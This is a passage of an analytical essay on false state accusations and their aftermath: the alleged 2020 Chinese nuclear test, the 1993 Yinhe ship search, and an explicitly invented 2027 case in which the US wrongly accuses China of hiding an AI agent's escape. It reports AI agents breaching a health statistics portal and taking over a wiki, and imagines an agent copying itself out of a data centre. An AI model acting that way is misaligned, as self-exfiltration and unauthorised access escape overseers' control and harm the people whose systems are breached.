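The United States made a similar accusation against China, this time openly, on 6 February 2026. At a disarmament meeting in Geneva, Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, said that China had secretly tested a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020 and had tried to hide the test by muffling the explosion. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes DiNanno's statement as the first direct US accusation that China had violated its obligations under the test ban treaty. China called the accusation groundless and said that the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests, which President Donald Trump had announced the previous October.

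Another US official, Christopher Yeaw, gave more details on 17 February. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded a signal of magnitude 2.75, which he said came from China's main test site, Lop Nur, about 450 miles away. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything other than an explosion (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). He would not say whether the United States had further intelligence.

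The organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network first said that it had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test that day. Eleven days later it said that it had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, but could not tell what had caused them. The two statements are compatible, but Osugi (2026) notes in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* that nobody has explained the change, and that the published coordinates lie well over 100 km from the test site.

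NORSAR could not tell whether the event was an earthquake or an explosion either. The P waves were strong compared with the S waves, which fits an explosion, but small earthquakes can produce the same pattern at a single station. With only one good recording, its scientists also could not locate the event precisely, whereas in 1997 they could compare recordings from stations in several countries.

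The claim that China muffled the explosion makes the signal harder to interpret. NORSAR estimates that an ordinary explosion with this signal would have had a yield of 3 to 15 tons. Liang cites a US National Academies report which found that a cavity in rock could reduce the apparent size of a test by a factor of 20 to 40. If China used such a cavity, the real yield would have been

3 × 20 = 60 tons at the low end and 15 × 40 = 600 tons at the high end.

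A faint signal is therefore roughly what one would expect from either a hidden test of this size or a tiny earthquake, so its size gives little reason to prefer one explanation. The shape of its waves only somewhat favours an explosion. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by Rodgers and Bermudez, compared satellite images of one part of the site from March and late June 2020 and found no significant change. However, China could have tested elsewhere at the site or left no visible trace.

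The accusation against China remains disputed and may be true, and the United States has not retracted it. The 1997 mistake is a reason to ask Washington for its full evidence, but it is weak evidence about what happened in China in 2020.

The treaty provides for consultations and on-site inspections in cases like this, but only once it is in force. China and the United States are among the countries that must ratify it first, and neither has. Rodgers and Bermudez propose that the United States, Russia and China visit one another's test sites. Such visits could help with the next suspicious tremor, but they would probably come too late to establish what happened at Lop Nur in June 2020.

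## The 1993 search of the Chinese ship Yinhe

Russia seems to have moved on from the false charge about the Kara Sea earthquake, but China did not forget an earlier false accusation. In the summer of 1993, the US government said that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe ("Milky Way"), was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. A search found none. The experiments and polls described so far covered people who might go on believing an accusation they had heard. The damage in China came from the memory of being falsely accused, not from the continued influence effect, since the Chinese government had denied the accusation from the start.

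### From Dalian to the Gulf

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemicals on Chinese Ship Usable for Arms, U.S. Says* (1993), US intelligence learned early that summer that Iran had placed a large order with China for chemicals that could be used in weapons. When the Yinhe left the port of Dalian on 15 July, the United States began to track and photograph it. Intelligence officials believed that it carried "tens of tons" of thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas, and thionyl chloride, which can be used to make both mustard gas and nerve agents. That January, China and Iran had both signed a treaty banning chemical weapons.

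John Tkacik, then a China analyst at the State Department, described the affair in a 2001 interview, from which van Heijst has published excerpts. He and his colleagues thought they had "solid gold intelligence". It went into the president's daily briefing, and the national security adviser, Anthony Lake, insisted on acting. The CIA worried that if Washington told Beijing too early, somebody would get rid of the evidence. American diplomats therefore began by asking the Chinese Foreign Ministry whether Chinese law allowed the sale of such a chemical abroad. The ministry said selling it to Iran would be illegal. The US ambassador told the ministry about the Yinhe only when the ship had left Chinese ports.

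The Americans nearly settled the matter in Singapore, where customs officers found the suspect container on the ship's cargo list. The containers were packed too closely for anyone to open the doors, so the officers shone their flashlights into the hold and gave up. In Jakarta, US military attachés watched the ship throughout its 12 hours in port. Tkacik's memory is not reliable on every point, since he dates the Jakarta stop to late August, when the ship had already been near the Persian Gulf for weeks.

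China made the dispute public on 8 August by complaining that American warships and aircraft were harassing the ship. US officials, who had been quietly trying to persuade Beijing to call it home, then made their accusation openly. The Independent's *US cargo threat* quotes Warren Christopher, the secretary of state, as saying, "We have reliable information that there are chemical weapons on board that ship." His claim went further than the intelligence, which concerned ingredients for chemical weapons.

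The United States had no legal right to board the ship on the high seas, but it could make it hard for the ship to dock anywhere. *US thwarts 'suspicious' cargo ship* (Richards, 1993) reports that the United Arab Emirates, under pressure from Washington, refused to let the Yinhe unload at Dubai, and that US Navy ships kept it from entering the Gulf. The US government denied that its navy had interfered. Other Gulf states also turned the ship away, apparently to stay out of the quarrel. The Yinhe spent 24 days in international waters and ran short of water and fuel. According to The Independent, China's president, Jiang Zemin, personally assured visiting US congressmen that the ship carried no banned ingredients. China offered to have the cargo checked at Dubai.

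### The search at Dammam

Saudi Arabia, which was on good terms with both governments, offered a way to resolve the dispute. The Los Angeles Times' *Saudis May Inspect Chinese Cargo Due in Iran* (1993) describes a plan for the ship to dock at the Saudi port of Dammam, where Saudi officials would direct the search. American officials avoided calling this a deal, apparently because Beijing held that Chinese shipping was its own affair. The newspaper noted that it was hard to see why China would agree to a search if the chemicals were aboard.

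The ship docked on 27 August. Chinese and Saudi officials searched it with advice from American experts, and Tkacik recalled that about 23 people from the CIA attended. The searchers went straight to the container they had come for and found "toys, ballpoint pens, and a lot of anodyne stuff." They then worked through the rest of the ship's 600 containers, of which only about 25 were thought to be bound for Iran. On 4 September, representatives of China, Saudi Arabia and the United States signed a certificate stating that the cargo included no chemical weapons materials.

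Few retracted accusations are tested so thoroughly. The search took place in a third country and covered the whole cargo instead of a sample, and the accuser signed the result. The pens found on board also matched China's statement in August that the cargo for Iran consisted of stationery, metals and machine parts.

### An apology refused

The State Department said in a written statement the same day that the search had "revealed no evidence of these chemicals aboard that ship," according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*. The department called the inconvenience to the Yinhe and to the Saudi and Chinese governments "unfortunate" and thanked China for its help. It also said that the original information had come from several credible sources and that the spread of dangerous weapons required the United States to act on such information.

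This barely counted as a retraction. The department admitted that its claim had no support, but it did not say that the intelligence had been wrong or that China had told the truth. Unlike the officials in the Kara Sea case, it could not say that nobody had made an accusation, because the secretary of state had made this one on the record.

The Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship* reports that China demanded a public apology and $13 million in damages the next day. The Foreign Ministry called the United States a "self-styled world cop", and the Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, ran a front-page editorial. Washington refused both demands, according to the South China Morning Post's *Yinhe incident shows US in a bad light*. In the cucumber case, by contrast, the city of Hamburg eventually paid one of the companies it wrongly named.

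China had other reasons to make the most of the affair. In late August, the United States had imposed trade sanctions on it for allegedly sending Pakistan parts of the M-11, a missile that can carry a nuclear warhead. The International Olympic Committee was also about to choose the host of the 2000 Games, and some members of the US Congress opposed Beijing's bid. The Chinese government resented the timing of both accusations. Sydney beat Beijing by 45 votes to 43 in September, but nobody has shown that the Yinhe affair lost Beijing any votes.

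The American argument against apologising was that an apology might suggest it had been wrong to act at all. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, told the Los Angeles Times that a country with a tough policy on dangerous weapons must act on credible information and will sometimes be mistaken. That is a fair defence of asking for a search, but a government can defend the search and still apologise for having said publicly that it knew what was in the containers. One senior official told the same newspaper anonymously that he did not care whether the chemicals had been on the ship, because what counted was that people saw the United States act. A reader in Beijing could reasonably have concluded that the truth of the charge had never mattered much.

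### Where the chemicals might have gone

After the search, some American officials still believed the ship had carried the chemicals. They privately told the Los Angeles Times that the intelligence services were still sure the cargo had been on board when the ship left China, and that somebody must have secretly unloaded it or dumped it at sea. "You can't track a ship minute by minute," one of them said.

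Whether this was reasonable depends on how easily the crew could have got rid of the cargo. Suppose an official was 90% sure before the search that the ship had left China with the chemicals, which gives odds of 9. If there never were any chemicals, a search was certain to find none. If there were, it might still find none because the crew had dumped them. An official who put the chance of successful dumping at one half would multiply the odds by 0.5 and remain 82% sure. With a chance of one in ten, belief would fall to 47%, and with one in fifty, to 15%. (These numbers are illustrative.)

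The evidence points to the lower end. The US Navy had followed the ship closely for weeks, and American attachés had watched it in Jakarta. The *South China Morning Post* commentary at the time called the dumping theory an insult to America's own satellites and navy. If customs officers in Singapore could not open the suspect container because of the ones around it, the crew would also have had trouble reaching it at sea. They would then have had to replace the chemicals with toys and pens.

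Other officials suspected that China had fed the United States false intelligence to embarrass it. The Wisconsin Project's *China Caught Selling Poison Gas Ingredients to Iran* reports that James Lilley, a former US ambassador to China, said in the mid-1990s that Washington "fell right into their trap". Tkacik said in 2001 that his colleagues had wondered about a trap even before the search, and never worked out whether China had set them up or they had been unlucky.

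A trap would explain why China publicised the dispute and agreed to a search, but so would the ship simply not carrying the chemicals, and nobody has produced any evidence of a trap. China also badly wanted to host the Olympics, and had no obvious reason to spend the weeks before the vote in the news, accused of selling poison gas ingredients to Iran. The trap theory appeals to the people who made the mistake because it turns their false accusation into further evidence that China is devious.

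Di Hua, a Chinese arms control specialist at Stanford University, offered another explanation in early 1994. He said that an early version of the ship's cargo manifest had listed the two chemicals, but that Chinese customs had restricted their export. He also said that the Chinese government did not want to sell them to Iran and did not know about the shipment until it intercepted an American intelligence report.

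This is only one scholar's account, but it fits the known facts better than dumping or a trap. It explains why several sources told the Americans about the chemicals and why the ship was not carrying them. Tkacik similarly suggested that, through bad luck, a container had perhaps failed to reach the right place at the right time. If Di was right, the United States identified an attempted sale but wrongly assumed that it had gone ahead. China would then have done what Washington wanted and been publicly accused anyway.

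Di also argued that the Americans should have told China privately instead of making the charge in public while the ship was at sea. This criticism is less fair, because the Americans went to the Foreign Ministry first and China made the dispute public. But to guard against a cover-up, they waited until the ship had left Chinese ports, where the Chinese authorities could most easily have opened the container. The delay helped turn a customs matter into an international confrontation.

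### Later American accusations

According to Tkacik, the Chinese brought up the Yinhe "from that point on" whenever the United States said it had intelligence about weapons sales, and said they would no longer listen. Chinese officials and journalists immediately began describing the Yinhe charge in the same words they had been using about the missile parts for Pakistan, to suggest that if American intelligence could be wrong about the ship, it could also be wrong about the missiles.

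The argument has some force, but one mistake should not change a well-informed person's opinion very much. If an intelligence service has been right in eight of its last ten accusations, another error lowers its record from 80% to 73%. But most people cannot see the record, because intelligence agencies keep their successes secret. The Yinhe was one of the few cases in which the public learned what was in the containers, and for someone who knew of no other case, the American record was zero out of one.

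The affair's effect on China's conduct is harder to judge. The Chinese government was already denying the missile charge before the search of the Yinhe, and it would presumably have kept denying it anyway. A state that has sold missile parts has a strong reason to reject intelligence about the sales, whether or not another ship was falsely accused. The false accusation gave China a better argument for a position it already held. That argument may have mattered more to third countries, which had less of a stake and might otherwise have believed the United States.

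Gates feared that the embarrassment would make everyone in the US government "super-cautious". There are signs of this in the Wisconsin Project's report. It describes a series of secret shipments of poison gas ingredients from China to Iran in the two years or so after the search, and says that the United States "may be shy" about confronting China without conclusive evidence. If so, the false accusation gave some protection to the people who really were shipping these ingredients.

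But the officials who spoke to the Wisconsin Project mostly gave another reason. One said that Washington looked the other way mainly because of China's potential as a market. The United States also continued to punish some of those involved, imposing sanctions on people and companies from Europe, Australia and Israel for supplying Chinese chemicals to Iran in 1994, and then on three front companies with offices in Hong Kong. Trade explains most of its reluctance to take on the Chinese government itself, whether or not the Yinhe incident contributed.

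### The spy plane and the Touska

On 1 April 2001, a US Navy surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter jet near the island of Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died. Each government blamed the other. The political scientists Joseph Cheng and King-Lun Ngok wrote in 2004 that Chinese officials and the public generally saw the Yinhe affair as a display of American "hegemonism", or domination of weaker countries. They argued that this view influenced how people saw the collision. Joseph Fewsmith, a China specialist at Boston University, told a US House hearing in April 2001 that the Yinhe had become a standard example of American bullying.

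The memory of the Yinhe search had therefore lasted almost eight years, but by then there were other grievances. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States called the bombing a mistake, but many Chinese people did not believe it. Someone who was angry about the collision in 2001 would probably have been angry without the Yinhe, but the older case made the newer ones look like part of a pattern.

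After the collision, China again demanded an apology, and this time the United States sent a letter saying that it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the plane's landing in China without permission. China released the American crew the same day. The letter ended the standoff, but resentment remained, and the two cases differ too much to show what an apology would have achieved in 1993.

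At first, the Chinese authorities tried both to use public anger over the Yinhe and to contain it, telling people that the accusation did not represent the official position of the US government or the views of most Americans. Nationalist feeling grew anyway as the news spread in China, according to a 1998 article by the historian Guangqiu Xu. So propaganda was probably not the only cause of the resentment, although later retellings helped to sustain it, much as Spanish broadcasters sustained the accusation against ETA.

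More than thirty years later, the story still circulates. *“Breathing Fire” After Yinhe Embarrassment, China’s Pledge To Counter U.S. GPS*, an article on the defence news site The EurAsian Times, presents it as a humiliation that China would not forget. The article shows that writers still find the story useful, but not how many people in China know or care about it.

Chinese officials had a good opportunity to bring up the Yinhe in April 2026, when US forces fired on and seized an Iranian cargo ship, the Touska, that was trying to run an American blockade of Iran's ports. Fox News reported that the ship had recently stopped several times at Zhuhai in southern China and that American forces were searching it for cargo with both civilian and military uses. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun expressed concern over the "forced interception" and urged all sides to avoid escalation,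 according to Reuters (2026). He does not seem to have mentioned the Yinhe, and there is no clear sign that any other Chinese official did that spring.

The Touska was Iranian, not Chinese, and Beijing wanted the Strait of Hormuz reopened to shipping. A government can remember an insult but not mention it when it wants calm, so official silence is weak evidence that China has forgotten the Yinhe. An angry official reference would also be weak evidence that the public still resents the search.

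### The claim about BeiDou

The largest consequence that people attribute to the affair is BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system. In the usual story, the United States jammed or switched off the ship's GPS signal, leaving the crew lost at sea, and China decided never to depend on American satellites again.

The GPS claim is a Chinese allegation without good independent evidence. In August and September 1993, the Los Angeles Times reported Chinese complaints about bullying, surveillance and the blocked delivery, but its main reports on the dispute do not mention GPS. The Yinhe could have been stranded even with working GPS, since no port would take it. Switching off the civilian signal from a GPS satellite would have affected ships and aircraft across a large part of the world, and others would probably have noticed. Local jamming by a nearby warship is more plausible, and nobody has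 ruled it out.

Even a false GPS story could have led China to want its own navigation system, provided its leaders believed it in 1993. Chinese media link the affair to a letter in which the space engineer Sun Jiadong and a senior defence official, Shen Rongjun, proposed a national navigation system. The Chinese government dates the start of work on the first version of BeiDou to 1994, which is consistent with that link.

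Other evidence suggests that the project had causes besides the Yinhe. The EurAsian Times says that the affair sped up the project but that the idea dates from the 1980s. Chan, in *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*, reports that a retired senior military official gave a different reason, the Taiwan Strait missile crisis of 1996. The headline refers to the Chinese military's humiliation in that crisis, although some later accounts apply the phrase "unforgettable humiliation" to the Yinhe. The crisis came too late to explain why the project started in 1994, but it may explain why China went on to build a much larger global system.

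Even without the humiliation, China's military had reason not to rely on a signal that Washington could deny it in a war. The European Union built its own system, Galileo, partly to avoid depending on the American military, although nobody had stopped a European ship. The Yinhe incident probably helped BeiDou's supporters argue for it and may have brought it forward a little, but China would almost certainly have built it anyway.

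### How soon the two governments moved on

The dispute did little lasting harm to official cooperation. The Los Angeles Times' *No Weapons Chemicals Found on Gulf Ship, China Says* (1993) reports that both governments were trying to ease tensions even before the search ended. A senior State Department official said Washington was open to a settlement of the missile sanctions, which American companies feared would cost them several hundred million dollars in sales. A Chinese spokesman replied that China always preferred dialogue.

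Jiang then chose a conciliatory policy, which he summed up in sixteen Chinese characters calling for more confidence and cooperation and for avoiding trouble and confrontation. Hardliners and some military officers thought his response was weak. The political scientist Kai He credits this approach with helping to improve relations. Jiang met President Bill Clinton in Seattle that November, eleven weeks after the three governments signed the certificate. In October 1994, China promised not to export missiles like the M-11, and the United States agreed to lift the sanctions.

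Jiang had strong reasons to get along with the United States, above all trade, so the quick recovery in relations does not show that he or anyone else had forgiven the accusation. Relations became much worse in 1995 and 1996, but over Taiwan. Judged by conduct, the damage from the Yinhe incident therefore lasted weeks or months, unless one counts its small contribution to BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system.

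Belief in the charge lasted longer among some of the people who had made it. In the mid-1990s, Lilley still spoke of a trap, and the Wisconsin Project still treated dumping as a possibility. Pollsters do not seem to have asked ordinary Americans whether they thought the chemicals had been on the ship, so it is unclear how far the belief spread or when it faded.

The affair's clearest lasting effects were on inferences and attitudes in China, and they harmed the United States. Chinese officials took the affair as a reason to doubt American intelligence, and many people in China took it as proof that the United States bullied weaker countries. Both views lasted at least until 2001. The doubt about American intelligence is better documented, because Tkacik heard it from the Chinese side in later disputes. The effect on attitudes is harder to establish, because there is no measurement from before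 August 1993 and many Chinese already resented the United States, which had imposed sanctions after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

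## A false accusation of a hidden AI accident between the United States and China

No government seems to have accused another of hiding an AI accident and then withdrawn the charge. Any estimate of the damage from such a charge therefore has to rely on the experiments and on older cases such as the Yinhe. The United States and China are the two states most likely to be involved in a real case. They have agreed to warn each other of AI incidents, but each accuses the other's companies of copying its AI models.

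### An alert channel without a threshold

On 20 September 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although Beijing most wanted to reopen them. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

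China accepted the idea within a week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the statements the two governments issued after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. In both statements, the governments promise a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and another round of talks in or by November. The main difference is that the White House writes "SI", for "super intelligence", where the Chinese text has "AI".

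Neither statement obliges anyone to use the channel. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the public documents did not specify who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert. Xi and President Donald Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its export limits on advanced AI chips just before the meeting. Five days after the meeting, a commentary in the Chinese business publication Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next round of talks as due that month. Neither government seems to have announced that the channel is working.

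According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in November that the talks were meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". But a channel with no threshold for which accidents to report could cause misunderstandings too. A Chinese official might honestly think a failed experiment was too minor to report, and an American official might honestly call the silence a broken promise. Since September, if a government keeps quiet about an accident at home, its rival can accuse it of failing to send a warning, as well as of secrecy.

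Researchers on both sides worry about misreadings of this kind. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical event for an attack. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, has published a similar warning about cyber incidents involving AI. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a participant in a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese experts says the two governments do not trust each other on these issues and talk out of "mutual interest".

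### Charges and incidents already in the news

On 8 September 2026, the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American AI models, or training a model on the output of a more capable one. Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that the agencies named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai and said the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness." China's Foreign Ministry told the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears". AFP's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) reports that in July, after Washington had threatened sanctions over distillation, China's commerce ministry said many American companies distilled Chinese models.

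The distillation charge concerns copying rather than an accident, and the United States has not withdrawn it. It may also be true. It still shows that a public accusation about AI does not necessarily stop the two governments from cooperating on AI, because they agreed on the incident channel less than three weeks later. But the agencies moved easily from what companies had done to what the Chinese government probably knew. An accusation about an accident in a company's data centre would need the same step to become a charge that the state had hidden it.

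Real incidents would make such an accusation believable. In June 2026, an OpenAI model breached the Australian health statistics portal during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. OpenAI agents also took over a German wiki. By September, stories about rogue agents were on the agenda for Xi's visit, according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*.

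These incidents happened at an American company, but an American could fairly reason that Chinese laboratories train similar agents and must have had similar accidents. Taking the lack of Chinese reports as proof of a cover-up would be much weaker reasoning, because there would also be no reports if the accidents had not happened or if nobody in China had noticed them.

### Four weeks in March

The following events are invented, as is the company, Beiyan.

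- 2 March 2027: One of Beiyan's largest data centres, in northern China, suddenly shuts down. Satellite images show its cooling towers going cold, and customers abroad lose access to its models. American analysts notice a burst of outgoing data just before the shutdown.
- 3 March: Beiyan says it is carrying out planned maintenance.
- 6 March: An American newspaper quotes unnamed officials who say that an AI agent tried to copy itself out of the building and that engineers cut the power to stop it.
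- 9 March: The US secretary of state accuses China of hiding a serious AI accident. China denies it. Washington suspends the AI dialogue and bars federal contractors from using Beiyan's models.
- 30 March: The State Department publishes a correction. A burst pipe had flooded the cooling plant, and the outgoing data was an automatic backup. No AI agent had tried to escape.

The correction is better than most of the historical ones. It has a date, it comes from the accuser and it gives another cause that explains both the shutdown and the burst of data. It also confirms that Beiyan lied when it described a shutdown caused by a flood as planned maintenance, perhaps because it was afraid of losing customers. Many people will remember only that a Chinese company covered something up, which is true, and will feel that the secretary of state was more or less right.

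China could make the same mistake about an American laboratory. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by ThePrint, said that the Chinese side had expressed concern about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. OpenAI's incidents would make a false Chinese accusation easy to believe.

### The American public after the correction

Most Americans would know nothing about Beiyan except the accusation, so on the facts of the case they would resemble the readers of the warehouse story. In the pooled experiments, most of them with invented stories, roughly a third of a false claim's effect survived the correction. Suppose 20% of Americans would have suspected an AI accident at Beiyan anyway, and the accusation raises this to 60%. If a third of the increase survives, 33% will still suspect one after they read the correction. But if only half the public hears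 of the correction, the national figure will be about 47%. (The starting figures are invented, and the experiments measured the strength of people's reliance on a claim, not the share who believed it.)

Poor coverage of the correction could therefore do as much harm as people's reluctance to accept it. This is a realistic worry, since in 2004 most Americans thought their government was still saying that Iraq had possessed banned weapons. A newspaper that reported the accusation about a runaway agent on its front page may give only a paragraph to the correction that a pipe had burst.

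After that, belief in the accusation would depend largely on whether anyone kept using the story. Supporters of tighter chip controls might, just as opponents of the nuclear test ban cited the Kara Sea affair. They could do so without repeating the false claim, by saying that Washington took four weeks to find out what had happened in a Chinese data centre, so a real accident could easily go unnoticed.

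People would probably keep their conclusions about China even after they stopped believing in the accident. Van Huijstee and colleagues found that corrections undid belief in a false claim more easily than they undid the opinions readers had formed about a person because of it. An American could accept that a pipe burst and still conclude that China would never report a real accident. Beiyan's lie about maintenance gives her some reason to think so.

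General attitudes toward China would probably change less, because most Americans formed them long before March. The evidence for this is indirect. Fact-checks about the war in Ukraine did not change people's feelings about the states involved, but the false claims may never have affected those feelings.

The ban on Beiyan's models could be the accusation's longest-lasting effect. An official who proposed lifting it would gain little and might look soft on China. The government could also cite the distillation charge as a reason to keep the ban, and it would then be hard to tell whether the false accusation still affected policy. The suspended talks would be easier to restart, because both governments had wanted them before the accusation.

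### Beijing and other governments

The Chinese government would not suffer from the continued influence effect in the usual way, since it denied the charge from the start. But it might not be sure that its denial was true, because a company that lied to its customers could also lie to the ministry that asked it about the shutdown. In the account of the Yinhe incident that best fits the facts, Beijing first learned from American intelligence that somebody had tried to ship the chemicals. If Chinese officials privately suspected Beiyan for a few weeks, they might be relieved by the correction as well as angry about the accusation.

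They would most likely conclude that American intelligence about AI was unreliable, and say so when the next warning came. Chinese officials used the Yinhe incident this way in later disputes about weapons. They would probably also group the Beiyan accusation with the distillation accusation, even though an error about one company's cooling plant is very little evidence about whether another company copied a model.

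Resentment could last for years, as it did after the search of the Yinhe. That affair humiliated China more visibly, because the ship spent weeks at sea and foreign inspectors went through its cargo. Beiyan's data centre has no stranded crew, but Chinese media could still make a symbol of it, particularly if the United States refused to apologise.

Official cooperation should recover sooner. The presidents met eleven weeks after the Yinhe search ended, and in 2026 both governments again had strong economic reasons to keep talking. BigGo Finance reports that the Shenzhen talks covered about $60 billion in tariff reductions and an extension of the trade truce. Cooperation on AI incidents might recover more slowly than trade. An official in Beijing who has just watched Washington portray a flood as a runaway AI will hesitate to report a minor accident through the channel, since the report could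 become the basis for another accusation. This would be the most harmful consequence, and outsiders could not see it because they would not know which warnings a government had withheld.

In other countries, people would have weaker feelings about China and less reason to follow the story to its end. After the cucumber scare, Spanish exports fell more in France than in Germany, where the accusation came from and where the correction presumably got more attention. A government in Southeast Asia might therefore still have a vague idea that something went wrong at Beiyan. It might also trust both powers a little less, the United States for making the accusation and China because Beiyan had lied.

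Foreign customers would matter more to Beiyan than foreign opinion. Associated Press reports that Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 have been making inroads in the United States and elsewhere. A business that uses a model online can often switch to a competitor quickly, and it has little reason to switch back when the old supplier is cleared. Frunet, the Spanish company that Hamburg named, won back few of its customers, although Spain's exports as a whole recovered in about eight months. Beiyan could easily lose its customers in the same way while China's other AI companies lost almost nothing.

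### Why innocence is hard to prove

In the older cases, investigators had physical evidence. Laboratories could compare bacteria from cucumbers with bacteria from patients, and inspectors could open every container on the Yinhe. Seismic stations in several countries recorded the Kara Sea earthquake, and Russia could not alter those recordings. Analysts outside Beiyan's data centre can see that the power went off and that data was sent out, but neither fact shows what the software was doing.

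The best evidence is in the company's own records, which its staff can delete or rewrite. Companies also routinely delete old logs to save space, so missing logs do not prove guilt. Even a complete set of logs from one building cannot show that no copy of an agent is running somewhere else. And since the two governments have not published a definition of a reportable incident, an accuser can always adopt a broader one. If no agent escaped, the accuser can suggest that one tried to, or that one did something else China should have reported.

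Suppose that China lets inspectors examine Beiyan's logs, and that a neutral official thinks a hidden accident is 50% likely. If there was no accident, the inspectors report a clean result with a probability of 0.95. If there was one, they still report a clean result with a probability of 0.6, because the company had weeks to tidy its records. By Bayes' rule, the calculation is

odds after a clean result = 1 × 0.6 / 0.95 = 0.63

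which is a probability of about 0.39. (These probabilities are illustrative.) The strong inspection in the example of Arden and Belmar lowered the same belief to 0.10. To match that, China would need about five clean results of the weaker kind, each independent of the others. Sending five teams to read the same logs would not be enough, because altered logs would fool all of them.

An innocent government would also take a risk by agreeing to the inspection, because the inspectors have a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. They would find something after 40% of real accidents, so an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 / 0.05 = 8 and would raise the official's belief in an accident from 0.50 to 0.89. If China were innocent, the official's belief after an inspection would average about 0.41. That is better for China than 0.50, but it's a small reward for opening a data centre to foreigners.

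An inspection to find out whether an agent escaped could expose valuable secrets. Inspectors would want the agent's instructions, a record of its actions and the data centre's network logs. They might also ask for the model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The logs could reveal customers, training methods and weak points in the company's security, as well as military work if the armed forces used the same data centre. Two governments that accuse each other's companies of copying models will be especially reluctant to share any of this.

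A refusal is therefore weak evidence of guilt. If a guilty government would refuse nine times in ten and an innocent one seven times in ten, a refusal should raise the official's belief that China is guilty only from 0.50 to 0.56. Many people would react much more strongly, because they would ask what China had to hide without considering how much an innocent AI company has to hide.

### Chatbots and the withdrawn story

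Some people would ask a chatbot what happened at Beiyan. Language models learn from text on the internet, which by April 2027 would contain thousands of copies of the accusation and probably fewer of the correction. No experiment seems to have tested whether models keep using a news story after its retraction. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. It deliberately trained models on false text, then checked both their direct answers and the decisions based on them.

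In their main test, the researchers trained eight models on false statements such as "Berlin is the capital of France". When asked about the capitals directly, the models preferred the false answer at least 95.8% of the time. The researchers then used the models' yes-or-no answers in a guessing game, in which a fixed rule picked one of eight cities. In the game, the false capital came up only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training. Some models that gave the right capital when asked directly still steered the game towards the wrong one. Training on true statements restored the models' correct answers about the capitals but did not restore their decisions in the game.

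A second test used real posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, which falsely claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people over the fires, but had charged only 24 of them with lighting fires deliberately. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on the false posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text, then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. The claim that police had made arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers after training on the false posts, 3 of 36 after the corrected versions and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Answers that made the claim often left out the inflated number. Misleading wording about arrests led the model to make the claim even when the training text gave the correct figure of 24.

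These results resemble the continued influence effect, though the cause may be quite different. They also varied across the three training runs with the false posts, in which the claim appeared in 5, 2 and 8 of 12 answers. The model was trained on either false posts or corrected ones, whereas real news about Beiyan would include both. Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, so they could find the State Department's correction.

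Even so, the experiments suggest that developers should check for the problem by asking about related topics as well as the shutdown itself. A chatbot might correctly answer that a burst pipe caused the shutdown but then, when asked for a briefing on Chinese AI policy, say that China has a habit of hiding AI accidents. Briefings were the worst case in the bushfire test, where seven of nine included the arson claim.

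Chatbots can also help correct false beliefs. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, had 67 people judge whether news items were real and then discuss them with a chatbot over a month. Accuracy rose by 21% during the discussions. But by the fourth week, people were 15.3% worse at judging new items on their own than they had been at the start. The 21% gain probably overstates how much the chatbot helps, because the researchers had removed the news items that it misjudged in advance.

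Rani and colleagues also describe earlier research in which chatbots reduced belief in conspiracy theories, but only when they gave people factual counterevidence. In the Beiyan case, a chatbot could cite the burst pipe. If China had kept all the evidence secret, the chatbot could offer little except the two governments' assurances.

### What Washington could have done

The United States could have asked China about the shutdown on 3 March, before anyone leaked it. A Chinese official might have learned about the flood with a few phone calls. However, asking privately also warns a guilty company, which may then delete records. Washington could reduce this risk by first saving its own satellite images and network data, and by asking China to preserve Beiyan's logs. It would also have to ask a specific question. In the Yinhe case, American diplomats did not name the ship until it had left Chinese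 ports.

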